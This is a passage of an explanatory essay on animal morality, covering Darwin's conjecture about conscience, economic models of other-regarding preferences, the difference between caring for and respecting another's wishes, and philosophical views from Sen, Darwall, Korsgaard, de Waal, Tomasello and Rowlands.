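# Moral capacities in social animals, and the difference between having preferences and respecting those of others

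## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and biologists who study animal morality ask whether any non-human animal has moral capacities, such as acting out of regard for others, following rules about how to treat companions, or feeling something like guilt. Nearly all Western philosophers since Aristotle have assumed that none does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026). That assumption has weakened in recent decades, as field and laboratory researchers have reported animals comforting, rescuing and feeding one another. Most of these animals live in groups, so the discussion is often about whether group life itself brings moral capacities with it. The answer also matters to a proposal that artificial agents might come to care about others by learning in groups, as social animals supposedly do.

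Three cases show the range of behaviour in question. At Arnhem Zoo in the Netherlands, chimpanzees that had stayed out of a fight would approach the victim and embrace it. *Reconciliation and consolation among chimpanzees* (de Waal and van Roosmalen, 1979) called such contact consolation and found that it typically involved an embrace, whereas former opponents typically kissed when they made up. A cow separated from her herd panics. In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), Charles Darwin passes on Francis Galton's report that half-wild cattle in southern Africa could not bear even a moment's separation. A honeybee worker that finds another worker's egg will usually eat it.

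The cow is the easiest to classify. She badly wants company, but that desire concerns her own situation. Darwin thought social animals came to feel uncomfortable alone because the discomfort keeps them with the group, where they are safer, much as hunger gets animals to eat. A cow can feel this discomfort without caring what happens to the animals around her, and Darwin knew of herds that drove out a wounded member or gored it to death. The bee's egg-eating helps the colony by keeping workers from reproducing, but a bee can eat an egg without any notion of that benefit.

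Concern for another is a serious explanation only in the chimpanzee's case, and even there others are possible. Wittig and Boesch (2010), in *Receiving Post-Conflict Affiliation from the Enemy's Friend Reconciles Former Opponents*, set out three explanations of why a bystander makes friendly contact after a fight: the contact may calm the victim, it may protect the bystander from becoming the next target, or it may repair relations on behalf of a friend who took part. Evidence that the victim calms down would not settle the motive. *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, a study of marmosets, points out that fights upset bystanders too, so a bystander may be seeking reassurance for itself, with the victim's relief as a by-product.

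### Darwin's conjecture

Darwin believed that nobody before him had approached the moral sense "exclusively from the side of natural history". In the first edition of *The Descent of Man* (1871), he proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense, or conscience, once its intellect was as developed, or nearly as developed, as a human's.

Darwin argued for it in four steps. First, social instincts lead an animal to enjoy the company of its fellows, feel some sympathy with them and help them, though only within its own group. Second, once its mental powers have developed, the animal constantly remembers its past actions and motives. Desires such as hunger or the wish for revenge are strong but end when satisfied, and are hard to recall vividly afterwards, whereas the social instincts are always present. An animal that stole from a companion when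 hungry will therefore later compare a faint memory of hunger with a social feeling that is still strong, and feel the dissatisfaction that any thwarted instinct produces. Darwin called this conscience. Third, once members of a group can use language to tell one another what they want, common opinion about how each should behave becomes a guide to action, because sympathy makes each of them care what the others think. Fourth, habit strengthens both the social instincts and obedience to the group.

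Darwin gave the example of a mother swallow who tends her nestlings, but late in autumn her urge to migrate may be stronger, and she leaves them to die. He thought she would feel an agony of remorse if her mind were active enough to keep picturing them after she had arrived and the urge had gone.

The argument depends mostly on the step about memory, which is open to doubt because some selfish desires last. Darwin admitted that the wish for another man's property is perhaps as persistent as any desire, and his only answer was that owning the thing generally pleases less than wanting it did. He also allowed that a man will feel no keen regret if his bad desire still seems as strong in recollection as his social instinct. Other people's disapproval then has to restrain him, or failing that, the fear of punishment. So "inevitably" looks too strong even on Darwin's own account, at least for individuals.

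Darwin's proposition is also easy to overstate. He defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to credit any of the lower animals with this ability. A monkey that risks its life for a companion therefore does not act morally in his sense, however much he admired it. Ten pages earlier, though, he had agreed with Louis Agassiz that dogs have something very like a conscience, which is hard to reconcile with this view. He did claim that living animals have the starting material for morality. Flack and de Waal (2000) took the title of *Any Animal Whatever* from his proposition and listed such material in monkeys and apes, including reciprocity, food sharing, reconciliation, consolation, and intervention in other animals' fights. They describe these as the building blocks of moral systems.

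### The hive-bees

Darwin did not expect every clever social animal to end up with human morals. Worker honeybees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill their daughter queens. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the conditions of a hive, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. He thought a bee with human intellect would still have a conscience, because it would feel some impulses as lasting and others as passing, and would look back with dissatisfaction whenever it had followed a passing impulse over a lasting one.

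On this account, conscience arises from the intellect, while the social instincts determine what it approves of. Natural selection built those instincts because they served the community, and hatred could serve it as well as love. Darwin gave the same kind of explanation for honeybees' killing of drones as for parental affection. Social instincts might therefore supply the content of a morality without making it kind. Anyone who argues that a highly social animal would treat others well if it were clever enough has to explain why bees are not a counterexample.

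Critics objected at once. The Darwin Correspondence Project recounts that *The Times* condemned the theory for undermining the foundations of social order. The religious writer Frances Power Cobbe protested that Darwin had made brutality moral wherever it was useful, and that being useful to a species is different from being right. Darwin replied in April 1871, through a letter from his wife Emma, that the principle of acting for the good of others in the community would still hold among the intellectual bees. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick felt sure that a superior bee would look for a milder solution. Darwin answered him in the second edition that people had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

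Neither reply answers Cobbe's objection. Bees would act for the good of the hive, and humans have often done no better, but she objected that no such fact about conduct makes the conduct right. But her objection does not refute the conjecture as a claim about psychology, since the idea of a bee whose conscience approves of killing is disturbing but coherent.

### Two senses of "moral"

Darwin and Cobbe were partly answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a descriptive sense of "morality", the code that a person or group actually lives by, from a normative sense, the code that is correct or best justified. For animals, the descriptive question is whether an animal has a moral psychology, meaning a mind in some way sensitive to moral matters. The evaluative question is whether it behaves well. Darwin's imaginary bee, for example, behaves horribly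 even though it has a moral psychology.

Popular reports tend to treat the two questions as one. At Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, a gorilla called Binti Jua cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure, and kept the other gorillas away until the keepers could fetch him. The American Legion gave her a medal for what she did, but that doesn't settle whether she acted out of concern for the boy. Most philosophers who write about morality in animals are asking the descriptive question, which outward behaviour alone cannot answer, since a machine with no mind could carry a child to a door.

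### Terms

Much of the disagreement comes from using the same words for an act and for the motive behind it. Sociality here means living in lasting groups whose members respond to one another. A herd of cattle is therefore social, whatever keeps the cattle together. In a eusocial species, such as the honeybee, members rear the young cooperatively, adult generations overlap, and the group divides into breeders and workers that breed little or not at all. Eusocial insects cooperate more closely than almost any other animals, but this describes how they live and reproduce rather than their motives. Darwin left insects out of his survey of sociability, although he granted that they aid one another in many important ways.

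Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success and lowers the actor's own, as when a worker bee rears the queen's offspring and has none herself. Psychological altruism is helping done for the other's sake. A mother who looks after her child for the child's sake is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, because the child's survival is part of her own reproductive success. When the motive is unknown, "prosocial behaviour" is the safer term because it covers any behaviour that benefits another. Ants reliably free nestmates from a snare, but Monsó and Andrews note in *Animal Moral Psychologies* that many people find it unlikely that ants have moral capacities. Similar rescues by rats are therefore open to the same doubt.

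Emotional contagion means automatically taking on another's emotional state. At an elephant camp in Thailand, Plotnik and de Waal (2014), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress*, saw bystanders match the behaviour and apparent emotion of the first elephant to become upset. Sympathetic concern means feeling for another in trouble and wanting to relieve their distress, not only one's own. Darwin watched somebody pretend to beat a lady who had a timid little dog on her lap. The dog jumped away, then tried repeatedly to lick her face when the beating was over. This was sympathetic concern if the dog wanted to comfort her, as Darwin believed, but not if it wanted to be comforted.

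The primatologist Teresa Romero told Scientific American's *Simian Solicitude* that an ape that had merely caught the victim's distress would look after its own feelings and probably turn away, so an ape that approaches must feel more than caught distress. The argument has some force, but as the marmoset researchers point out, a frightened animal may also approach others for its own relief.

A moral agent is a being that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does, such as an ordinary adult human. A moral patient is a being whose treatment matters morally for its own sake. A newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent. A cow may well be a moral patient too, whatever her moral capacities. The philosopher Mark Rowlands has added the moral subject, a being that sometimes acts for moral reasons, whether or not others can fairly hold it responsible.

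Social learning is learning that depends on observing or interacting with others. Darwin reports that when baboons in Abyssinia raided a garden, a youngster that made a noise got a slap from the others, which taught it to be silent. A baboon can learn to be silent without learning to care about the others or whether the raid succeeds for them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Six kinds of evidence bear on the descriptive question, and they differ a good deal in what they could establish even at their best.

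- Conceptual argument can clarify what would count as a moral capacity, and can expose a standard so demanding that many people would fail it. It cannot show that any animal has the capacity.
- Evolutionary models can show under what conditions a behaviour such as egg-eating or self-sacrifice will spread. The same model will often fit several motives, or none.
- Controlled experiments can separate motives by changing one condition and holding the others steady. *Does Sympathy Motivate Prosocial Behaviour in Great Apes?* compared how often apes of four species passed sticks to a companion that had or had not just suffered harm. Overall the harm made no difference, although orangutans in a sanctuary did help more after it. A negative result of this sort may reflect the task as much as the animal. With rats, experimenters can also block emotional responses by drugs or brain lesions. If helping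 then falls off, as Monsó and Andrews explain, emotion is at least part of what produces it, but the emotion need not be concern.
- Observation of herds and groups can show what animals do unprompted, and how often. The observer does not control what they are reacting to. Plotnik and de Waal could seldom tell what had upset the first elephant, so the bystanders may have been responding late to the same thing and not to her.
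- Studies of transmitted conduct can show that a way of behaving passes from one animal to another by social learning. They have a much harder time showing that a motive passes with it.
- Tests on artificial agents have one advantage over all work on animals. The experimenter writes the reward function, the rule that gives a learning agent the score that training pushes up, and so knows exactly what the training rewarded. Such tests can show whether considerate behaviour appears without a direct reward for it, and whether it lasts in new settings. They cannot show by themselves that the agent cares about anyone.

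## Having preferences, knowing another's preferences, and respecting them

To respect what a companion wants, an animal must do more than have preferences and know the companion's. We can distinguish four steps. First, an agent can have preferences. Second, it can represent another's preferences, meaning it has some idea of what the other would choose. Third, it can give those preferences positive weight, so that it is more ready to provide something because the other wants it. Fourth, it can treat them as a claim, which limits what it may do even when it would gain by ignoring them.

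Each step can occur without the next. A caterpillar eats some leaves and refuses others, but presumably has no idea that other caterpillars have preferences. A con man who preys on lonely widowers knows what they want, but pleases them only as far as he must to get their savings. A machine can likewise learn to predict what people want without caring whether they get it. A mother may know that her grown son wants to study music, and may want him to have what he wants, but still throw away his application form because she thinks dentistry would make him happier. She gives his wish some weight but doesn't accept that it limits what she may do.

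An agent respects another's preference when it treats the fact that the other wants something as a reason to act or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. The weak form requires only giving weight to what the other wants, while the stronger form requires treating that wish as a claim on the agent. An agent can benefit another without doing either.

### What a choice reveals

One influential approach in economics defines preferences by choices alone. As Sen (1977) explained in *Rational Fools*, anyone who takes x and rejects y has "revealed" a preference for x over y. Her utility is then a set of numbers, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. So anyone who chooses consistently will appear to maximise her own utility, even if she gives all her money away. Sen called this "definitional egoism" and noted that the preacher and philosopher Joseph Butler was already arguing against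 the idea in the 1720s.

The definition is convenient for studying animals, which cannot report their preferences. Under it, an ant that frees a nestmate from a snare when it could have walked on prefers to free her. But this only restates what the ant did, without explaining why.

Consistency is the one requirement of this approach that an animal could fail. Sen thought the requirement had real consequences but was hard to test, because people like variety and their tastes change over time. If a monkey chooses banana over grape in the morning and grape over banana in the afternoon, it may be inconsistent, or it may want grape because it has already eaten enough banana.

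### Putting another's payoff into the sum

To represent an interest in others, economists include the other's payoff in what the agent maximises. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

U is the number that the agent's choices maximise, and w is the weight it gives to the other's payoff. If w is zero, the agent ignores the other's payoff. If w is one, it counts the other's payoff as much as its own. If w is negative, it will give up some of its own payoff to make the other worse off.

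Suppose that option A gives the agent 5 and the other 0, while option B gives the agent 4 and the other 3. If the agent gives the other's payoff a weight of w, A is worth 5 to it and B is worth 4 + 3w, so it picks B if w is greater than 1/3. But picking B doesn't prove that w exceeds 1/3, because a selfish agent will also pick B if it expects a return favour worth more than 1. If the favour would be worth 4, a one-in-three chance of getting it is enough.

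Reciprocity is a third motive that fits. *Why social preferences matter* distinguishes it from calculation of this kind, because people who reciprocate respond to friendly or hostile treatment even when they expect no material gain. An animal motivated by reciprocity might pick B for a partner that had been kind to it and A for one that had not. To separate the three motives, an experimenter would have to rule out return favours and vary how the partner had behaved beforehand.

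If the agent gives up nothing by choosing B, so that the payoffs are 5 and 3, any positive w is enough to make it pick B. Many food-giving experiments with animals use this arrangement, so an animal that picks B may have only a very slight interest in its partner. A failure to favour B is more informative if the animal understands the choice, because even a tiny positive w should have led it to pick B.

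Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a different formula, for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, i and j, with payoffs x_i and x_j, it is:

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The expression max(x_j − x_i, 0) is the amount by which j is ahead, or zero if j is not ahead. So α measures how much i minds having less than j, and β how much i minds having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, less than one, and no greater than α, since people generally mind being behind more than being ahead. A person with a β of 0.5 who is ahead doesn't care whether she keeps a dollar or gives it to j, because giving it away costs her one dollar but narrows the gap by two.

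In the example, A leaves the agent 5 ahead and B leaves it 1 ahead. A is therefore worth 5 − 5β and B is worth 4 − β, so the agent picks B if β is greater than 1/4. The two formulas give similar results here, but they can give different results when the other would end up ahead. Suppose the agent gets 5 either way and can raise the other's payoff from 0 to 8. Under the weighted sum, it does this if w is positive. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, it does this only if 3α is less than 5β, that is, if being 3 behind bothers it less than being 5 ahead. An agent with an α of 2 and a β of 0.5 would leave the other with nothing.

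The same dislike of being behind can explain behaviour in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Responders often reject low offers, which hurts both players. Collins, in *Distribution*, points out that a weighted sum of the players' outcomes can produce a rejection only if one of the weights is negative. On the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting a share s of less than half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and rejecting it is worth zero. The responder therefore rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third of the money when α is 1.

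Fehr and Schmidt report that in almost every study the great majority of proposers offered between 40 and 50 percent. These offers may not reflect generosity, because even a selfish proposer has good reason to make a decent offer if they expect a low one to be rejected.

### What the other gets and what the other wants

In economics, an other-regarding preference is a preference about what another individual gets. It may be kind, envious or spiteful. Even a kind one need not involve respect for the other's preferences, because it can be defined without including what the other wants. Fehr and Schmidt, for example, define other-regarding preferences using monetary payoffs. The omission matters little in a laboratory where everybody would like more money, but it matters more with a gift of food or company, which the recipient may not want.

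A modeller could fix this by counting the other's satisfaction instead of the other's payoff. The agent would then need to know the other's preferences, and a positive w would amount to respect in the weak sense, but not yet to treating a preference as a claim. Suppose someone would gain 5 by borrowing his neighbour's bicycle, she would lose 3, and she has said no. Even if he counts her satisfaction as fully as his own, the sum is 5 − 3 = 2, so he takes the bicycle. If he treated her refusal as a claim, he would leave it alone, at least outside an emergency.

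Two more cases show the differences. In one, the agent buys a present for a friend. The agent loves liquorice, but the friend hates it and likes apples, which cost the same. In the other, the agent offers to carry an old man's shopping up the stairs. The old man would be safer with help but says he would rather carry it himself. The table shows what four kinds of agent would do. It assumes that nobody will return a favour, and that every agent except the egoist cares enough to give up 1 so that the other gets 3.

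| Agent | A (5, 0) or B (4, 3) | Liquorice or apples | Refused help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | A | No reason to buy either | Leaves him to it |
| Agent that projects its own tastes | B | Liquorice | Carries the bag if it would want help itself |
| Benefactor that ignores refusal | B | Apples | Carries the bag anyway |
| Agent that respects the other's wishes | B | Apples | Lets him carry it |

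None of these tests would be enough alone. The egoist does what the old man asks, but only because it has no interest in him. The con man would buy the apples if he wanted the friend's savings. Assuming that others share one's own preferences also often works, because companions tend to like the same things. A chimpanzee that hands over a banana because it likes bananas will usually please its partner. To test whether an animal knows what another wants, experimenters therefore have to give the partner a preference that the chooser does not share.

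Refusal of help is the hardest of these cases to study in animals. A person can say that she wants to be left alone, but an animal that pulls away may be refusing help, frightened, or in pain. If the helper stops, it may do so because it met resistance and not because the other was unwilling.

### Helping for one's own comfort

An agent can pass all of these tests and still be helping for its own sake, if it cannot bear to see others disappointed. Amartya Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment concerns this possibility. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), a commentary on his essay, quotes his example of torture. A person feels sympathy if knowing about the torture of others makes her sick, and shows commitment if it does not make her feel worse off but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something to stop it. Sen wrote that commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice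 and personal welfare".

Sen used "sympathy" more narrowly than people usually do. He thought action based on sympathy was in an important sense egoistic, because a person who feels others' pleasure and pain as her own can serve her own welfare by helping them. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, draws three conditions for such action from Sen's scattered remarks. The action must benefit another person, it must benefit the actor, and the actor must do it for her own benefit and not be willing to do it otherwise.

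Peacock also points out that people can feel sympathy without acting on it. Someone may be miserable at a stranger's misfortune and cheer up when a third person puts it right. People who do help may feel better afterwards even if they helped for some other reason. Likewise, a chimpanzee that embraces the victim of a fight may grow calmer without having done it to calm itself.

To identify commitment, Sen asked whether the person would have made the same choice if she had not expected it to be the best one for her own welfare. In the earlier example, suppose an agent picks B and gets a warm feeling worth 2 on top of its payoff of 4, for a total of 6, when A would have given it 5. An agent that would switch to A without the warm feeling was acting from sympathy in Sen's sense, while one that would still pick B was acting from commitment. The weighted sum fits both agents equally well, since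 3w can stand for the pleasure an agent gets from the other's payoff or for the importance it attaches to that payoff.

Commitment need not involve moral concern. Peacock gives the example of someone who helps another person in order to live by God's commandments. Her final goal is neither her own welfare nor the other person's good. Sen's idea of commitment also includes loyalty to a class or community, which can lead people to act against their own interests without making them care much about any particular member.

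Sen thought that a single ranking of outcomes could not represent all this, and he proposed that people also rank their rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers lamb to vegetarian food but wishes she didn't, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason. Sen used the term "rational fool" for someone with one all-purpose ranking, who made no distinction between what she wanted, what was good for her and what she thought right.

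It is doubtful whether any non-human animal ranks its own preferences. Sen held that investigators could not establish commitment by observing choices alone, and also needed introspection and discussion. This makes the question harder to settle, because researchers cannot discuss with a chimpanzee why it embraced the loser of a fight. Sen's counterfactual question is more useful here, since an experimenter can sometimes give an animal an easier way to feel better, such as leaving, and see whether the animal still helps.

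### Wanting things for other people

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different distinction, between personal preferences, which are about what I do or get, and external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. BLTC Research's *Preference* summarises this distinction from his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Dworkin was objecting to a form of utilitarianism in which the government adds up everybody's preferences and satisfies as many as it can. He argued that the government should count only personal preferences when it assigns goods and opportunities, because counting external ones means counting some people twice.

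Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last seat on a bus, and two of Ann's friends want her to have it. If all four preferences count, Ann wins three to one, although only two people wanted to sit down. Ben loses because he has fewer friends, which is no reason to think he needs the seat less. External preferences may also be hostile, as when somebody wants members of another race to have less.

The economists' other-regarding preferences, including the kind ones, are all external in Dworkin's sense. So is the mother's wish for her son to become a dentist. She may feel that she is thinking only of him, but she is acting on her own preference about his life. His wish to study music is the personal preference, and to respect it she would have to act on it, or at least not obstruct it. Without this distinction, it is easy to mistake a strong interest in another individual for respect. A male animal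 that guards a female all day has strong preferences about what she does, and they may be directly opposed to hers.

Michael Winger objected in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Dworkin's argument proved too much, because arguments for a welfare programme, or for any form of charity, must depend on external preferences. This seems wrong about welfare programmes. Poor people want food and housing for themselves, and a government can count those personal preferences even if nobody else cares about the poor. Winger has a better case with charity, since a donor does act on a preference about somebody else. But Dworkin was restricting which preferences should count when a government distributes goods to citizens, and a donor who gives away her own money isn't adding up citizens' preferences. His argument leaves individuals free to have kind preferences about one another and act on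 them.

### Care and respect

The mother cares about her son but fails to respect his wishes. The philosopher Stephen Darwall's work on care and respect helps explain how the two can conflict. Chambers, in *Welfare and Rational Care by Stephen Darwall*, summarizes his view that a person's welfare is what someone who cares for her should rationally want for her. This need not be what she wants for herself. Someone in a deep depression may feel unworthy of care and want nothing, while anyone who cared for her would want her to eat and see a doctor. Caring for someone therefore means being guided by her good, which sometimes involves hoping she won't get what she wants.

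Darwall argues in *Authority and Second-Personal Reasons for Acting* that rights, obligation and respect all involve what he calls second-personal reasons, which depend on somebody's authority to address a claim or demand to the person who has the reason. In the case of the old man on the stairs, his safety is a reason for anyone who cares about him to carry the bag, whatever he says. His "no" is a second-personal reason to leave the bag alone, because the shopping and the decision are both his, and it remains a reason even if he is wrong about the stairs.

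Someone can also respect another person's wish without moral concern for that person. A stranger may leave the bag alone because it isn't hers to take, yet not care whether the old man falls. So evidence that an animal leaves alone what its companions want to keep would not show that it is concerned for them, nor would evidence of concern show that it respects their preferences.

On Darwall's account, a second-personal reason must rest on a demand that somebody could address to the agent. This is a high standard for animals, which would apparently have to recognise a demand as more than a threat. A dog that stops pestering another when the other growls may simply not want to be bitten. A less demanding standard would be that an animal holds back because another doesn't want something, even though the other could not stop it and it loses something by holding back. This would not require any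 idea of authority, and researchers could at least look for it. A hungry dominant monkey that left food with a weaker one would be a candidate, provided the weaker monkey had no allies nearby.

### Whether respect is just one more preference

An obvious objection is that all these distinctions are only differences in preference, so an agent that respects others differs from an egoist only in what it wants. The agent that lets the old man carry his own bag presumably does so because it prefers to. It wants his wishes to prevail, as it also wants apples or company, and it is satisfying that preference just as the egoist satisfies his.

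In *Commitment as Motivation*, Cudd raises a related dilemma for Sen's view that some commitments displace the agent's own goals. If the motive for a committed action comes from outside the agent, the action doesn't really express her agency. If it comes from inside, it seems to be one of her own goals, so the commitment hasn't displaced them. Cudd's solution is a broader theory of agency that includes commitment as a motive.

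The objection is partly right, because in a wide sense of "prefer" people prefer whatever they deliberately do, so respecting another's wishes involves a preference. But this is true by definition, like the definitional egoism that Sen criticised, so it cannot show that the respectful agent is selfish. Even if the con man and an honest friend both do what they prefer, the widower still has good reason to want to know which of them is at the door.

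The con man and the honest friend differ in what their preferences are about and what would change them. If the widower starts to want something else, both will adjust, since both are paying attention. If his money runs out, only the con man will leave. The friend may enjoy the visits too, but that does not show that she comes for the enjoyment. Her enjoyment may depend on her already caring about him, since she would hardly be so pleased to see him cheerful if she did not care how he was.

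In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) agrees with Sen that a single notion of preference cannot capture everything that influences choice, but thinks economists should keep the single notion and analyse the different factors that determine preferences. The objection then loses most of its force, because we can grant that respect is a preference and still ask what produced it. This approach seems better for studying animals, since researchers have to start from their choices anyway.

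The objector might also say that treating a refusal as a claim is just having a very strong preference against overriding it. A modeller can represent it that way by subtracting 100 from the value of taking the bicycle once the neighbour has said no, and the formula will then predict that the borrower leaves it alone. But the same formula fits a borrower who is terrified of his neighbour. The two men would behave differently if she went away for a month and left the bicycle unlocked, and nobody could ever find out that it had been used.

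## Philosophical arguments about what a moral capacity requires

Someone can want her neighbour to keep his bicycle without asking whether she ought to want this. Philosophers disagree about whether such an unexamined wish can be moral. Much of the argument about animals depends on the answer, because hardly anyone thinks that an ape or a rat can examine its wishes and approve or reject them.

### Stepping back from a motive

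Christine Korsgaard, a contemporary Kantian, sets one of the highest standards for a moral capacity. In a 2006 commentary on Frans de Waal, quoted in Fitzpatrick's *Animal Morality*, she says that morality requires "normative self-government". On her view, unlike an ape that just has an urge to comfort a companion, a person can notice the urge and ask whether it really gives her a reason to act.

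Korsgaard argues that no animal other than humans acts morally, however kind it may be. In her view, to act morally is to act on a judgement about what one ought to do. To make such a judgement, an agent must be aware of its motive as a motive and ask whether it should act on it, which she thinks no other animal can do. She also denies that the difference between humans and other animals is one of degree, so she doesn't accept that apes have even the building blocks of morality.

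The third premise is the least controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, monkeys and dolphins can monitor how uncertain they are, but an animal could do that without asking whether its anger was justified. Marc Bekoff and Jessica Pierce, who credit wolves, rats and many other mammals with morality, agree that animals probably lack the self-government Korsgaard describes, but they don't think morality requires it.

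Korsgaard supports the first premise with her theory of obligation. She holds that moral claims get their authority from the agent's own will, because people bind themselves through reflection. On that theory, a creature that cannot reflect has no obligations to act on. Someone who thinks suffering is bad regardless of what anyone's will endorses does not have this reason to accept the premise.

Some critics reply that Korsgaard confuses what makes morality binding with what a mind needs to be moral. They point out that people believed murder was wrong long before any philosopher explained why. This reply is weaker than it looks, because those people were already judging what one ought to do, and Korsgaard thinks animals cannot make such judgments.

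Reflection is a plausible requirement for morality. The biologist Francisco Ayala argues that morality requires the ability to anticipate the consequences of one's actions, make value judgements and choose between courses of action. Monsó and Andrews doubt that only humans can do these things, and point out that these abilities matter just as much when someone is deciding whether to buy a house.

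### Rescuers and infants

Kristin Andrews and Lori Gruen object that accounts like Korsgaard's over-intellectualise morality. A man who jumps onto a railway line to save a stranger may act without thinking, and people admire him no less. Infants seem to prefer helpers to hinderers long before they can reflect on their preferences. If the rescuer and perhaps the infant are responding to moral considerations, morality can't require reflection.

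Fitzpatrick gives the Kantian reply, on Korsgaard's behalf, to studies showing that people rarely reflect. On this reply, the studies don't undermine her view because ordinary adults have the capacity to reflect even if they seldom use it, while animals lack it entirely. A rescuer who jumped without reflecting, for example, could have asked himself whether to jump.

The reply works better for the rescuer than for the infant, because a capacity the rescuer didn't use might still matter to what he did. He might have held back if he had seen that the "stranger" was a shop dummy, or that jumping would derail a train, so his judgement was in a sense available to him. But a dog that jumps into a river after a child might also hold back if the child turned out to be a log, and it doesn't need to examine its motives to do so. The Kantian has to explain why the man's ability to examine his motives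 makes his rescue moral when he didn't use it.

A Kantian can consistently deny that infants have a moral psychology yet, and it seems right that a baby who reaches for the helpful puppet isn't judging anyone's duty. It is harder to deny a moral psychology to an adult with a severe cognitive disability who has spent years looking after a frail parent.

### Correcting a feeling

David Hume and Adam Smith based morality on feeling, and Hume thought that animals shared some of the relevant feelings. Both thought that morality requires more than sympathy. For Smith, sympathy becomes moral judgement only when a person imagines how others see the situation and moves closer to what an impartial observer would feel. Hume required people to aim at a "general point of view", and he denied that animals have a sense of virtue or vice. Beth Dixon, whose approach is closer to Aristotle's, allows that animals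 may have compassion in a "thin", non-moral sense, but argues that moral compassion includes a judgement about whether the feeling is properly directed, such as whether its object deserves kindness.

Feelings need correcting when they favour some individuals over others for morally irrelevant reasons. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) notes that people feel more empathy for animals they find cute, although cuteness has no moral importance. Similarly, a nurse who gave the best care to her prettiest patients would need to correct her sympathies.

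But it doesn't follow that her feelings had nothing to do with morality before she corrected them. She may have cared about the pretty patients for their own sakes. Similarly, someone who gives his coat to a swindler posing as a beggar misdirects his compassion, but he still acts for another person's good. Correction makes sympathy fairer and more accurate, and it may be necessary for judging what is right. Dixon needs a further argument to show that moral concern requires correction.

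### Judging what does not affect oneself

De Waal credits apes with sympathy, empathy and a basic sense of fairness. He describes Krom, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who tried and failed to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. After she gave up, her nephew Jakie removed it and set it upright in front of her. De Waal thinks Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it.

Even so, he wrote in 2013 that he was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being, because "sentiments do not suffice". He saw little evidence that other animals judge whether actions that do not directly affect them are appropriate. In earlier work he stressed that humans explicitly teach that the community's interests should come before the individual's, and he thought warfare and language had helped produce such teaching.

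The evidence mostly supports his factual claim. Captive chimpanzees have looked longer at videos of infanticide than at videos of adults fighting or hunting monkeys, but they may have been surprised or alarmed rather than disapproving. In the 2026 preprint *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart report that when a male primate attacks an infant, most of the group usually breaks into calls of apparent alarm, protest and aggression. But many of the protesters might one day suffer from such attacks themselves. The researchers know of no report of primates objecting when a female abuses an infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend that has just groomed it.

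It is less clear whether the factual claim supports de Waal's conclusion. Disinterested judgement is a good sign of a moral code, because a person who objected only to lies told to her would seem to object to the harm and not to lying. But if de Waal has understood the behaviour correctly, Jakie was already acting for somebody else's benefit. An animal might care about its companions without judging how strangers treat one another.

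### Obligation between partners

Michael Tomasello traces obligation to shared intentionality, the capacity of two individuals to think of what they are doing as something "we" are doing. If two people are carrying a piano upstairs and one walks off, the other will feel wronged as well as inconvenienced. Tomasello argues that early humans acquired a sense of obligation to partners in this way, and later extended the "we" to the whole group, which gave them a more developed sense of how everyone should behave. He thinks other apes lack shared intentionality and so never began to develop this sense of obligation.

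Critics have mainly attacked the claim that only humans have a sense of obligation. Chimpanzees, bonobos and dogs sometimes try to get a partner to start again when a joint activity breaks off. This is weak evidence that they think of themselves and the partner as a "we", since a dog that drops a ball at someone's feet may just want the game to continue. Even if human obligation began with joint activities, that would not show that only humans have it, because other species might have developed something like it by a different route.

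Van Schaik and colleagues propose such a route, beginning with parental care. A bird that leaves its nest to find food has to feel drawn back to chicks it can no longer see or hear. The chicks, which want more care than the parent is willing to give, have expectations about what the parent will do. On this account, evolution later reused the same mechanisms for friendships between adults that depend on each other. The urge to help a partner becomes "minimal morality", which they define as a felt obligation. Expectations about the partner, which guard against freeloading, become "minimal normativity".

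The proposal has some physiological support. Wild chimpanzees had higher levels of the hormone oxytocin in their urine after grooming with a close companion, but not after grooming with other chimpanzees. Monkeys of several species are more likely to help a companion that has just groomed them.

This evidence shows a motive to help partners, but not a feeling of obligation. Van Schaik and colleagues treat "obligation" and "motivation" as two descriptions of the same thing, the first in the terms people use for themselves and the second in terms of behaviour. But people often feel a strong urge to do something without thinking they ought to, and think they ought to do things they have no urge to do. Darwin's swallow had "minimal morality" by this definition while it was feeding its nestlings, although Darwin didn't think it had a conscience.

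"Expectation" is ambiguous in the same way. A passenger expects the bus at nine and may be furious when it doesn't come, but expecting his brother to repay a loan is different, because he thinks his brother owes him the money. A young monkey's tantrum at weaning could come from either kind of expectation, or just from wanting milk.

### Rowlands's moral subjects

Mark Rowlands rejects the demand for reflection altogether. He thinks Kantians and Aristotelians share a chain of reasoning that runs from scrutiny to control, normativity and finally morality. On this reasoning, an animal cannot scrutinise its motives, so it can neither embrace nor resist them and has no control over them. Without control, it makes no sense to say that the animal should resist its motives, so they have no normative grip, meaning that they set no standard it could meet or fail to meet. Motives with no normative grip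 cannot be moral reasons.

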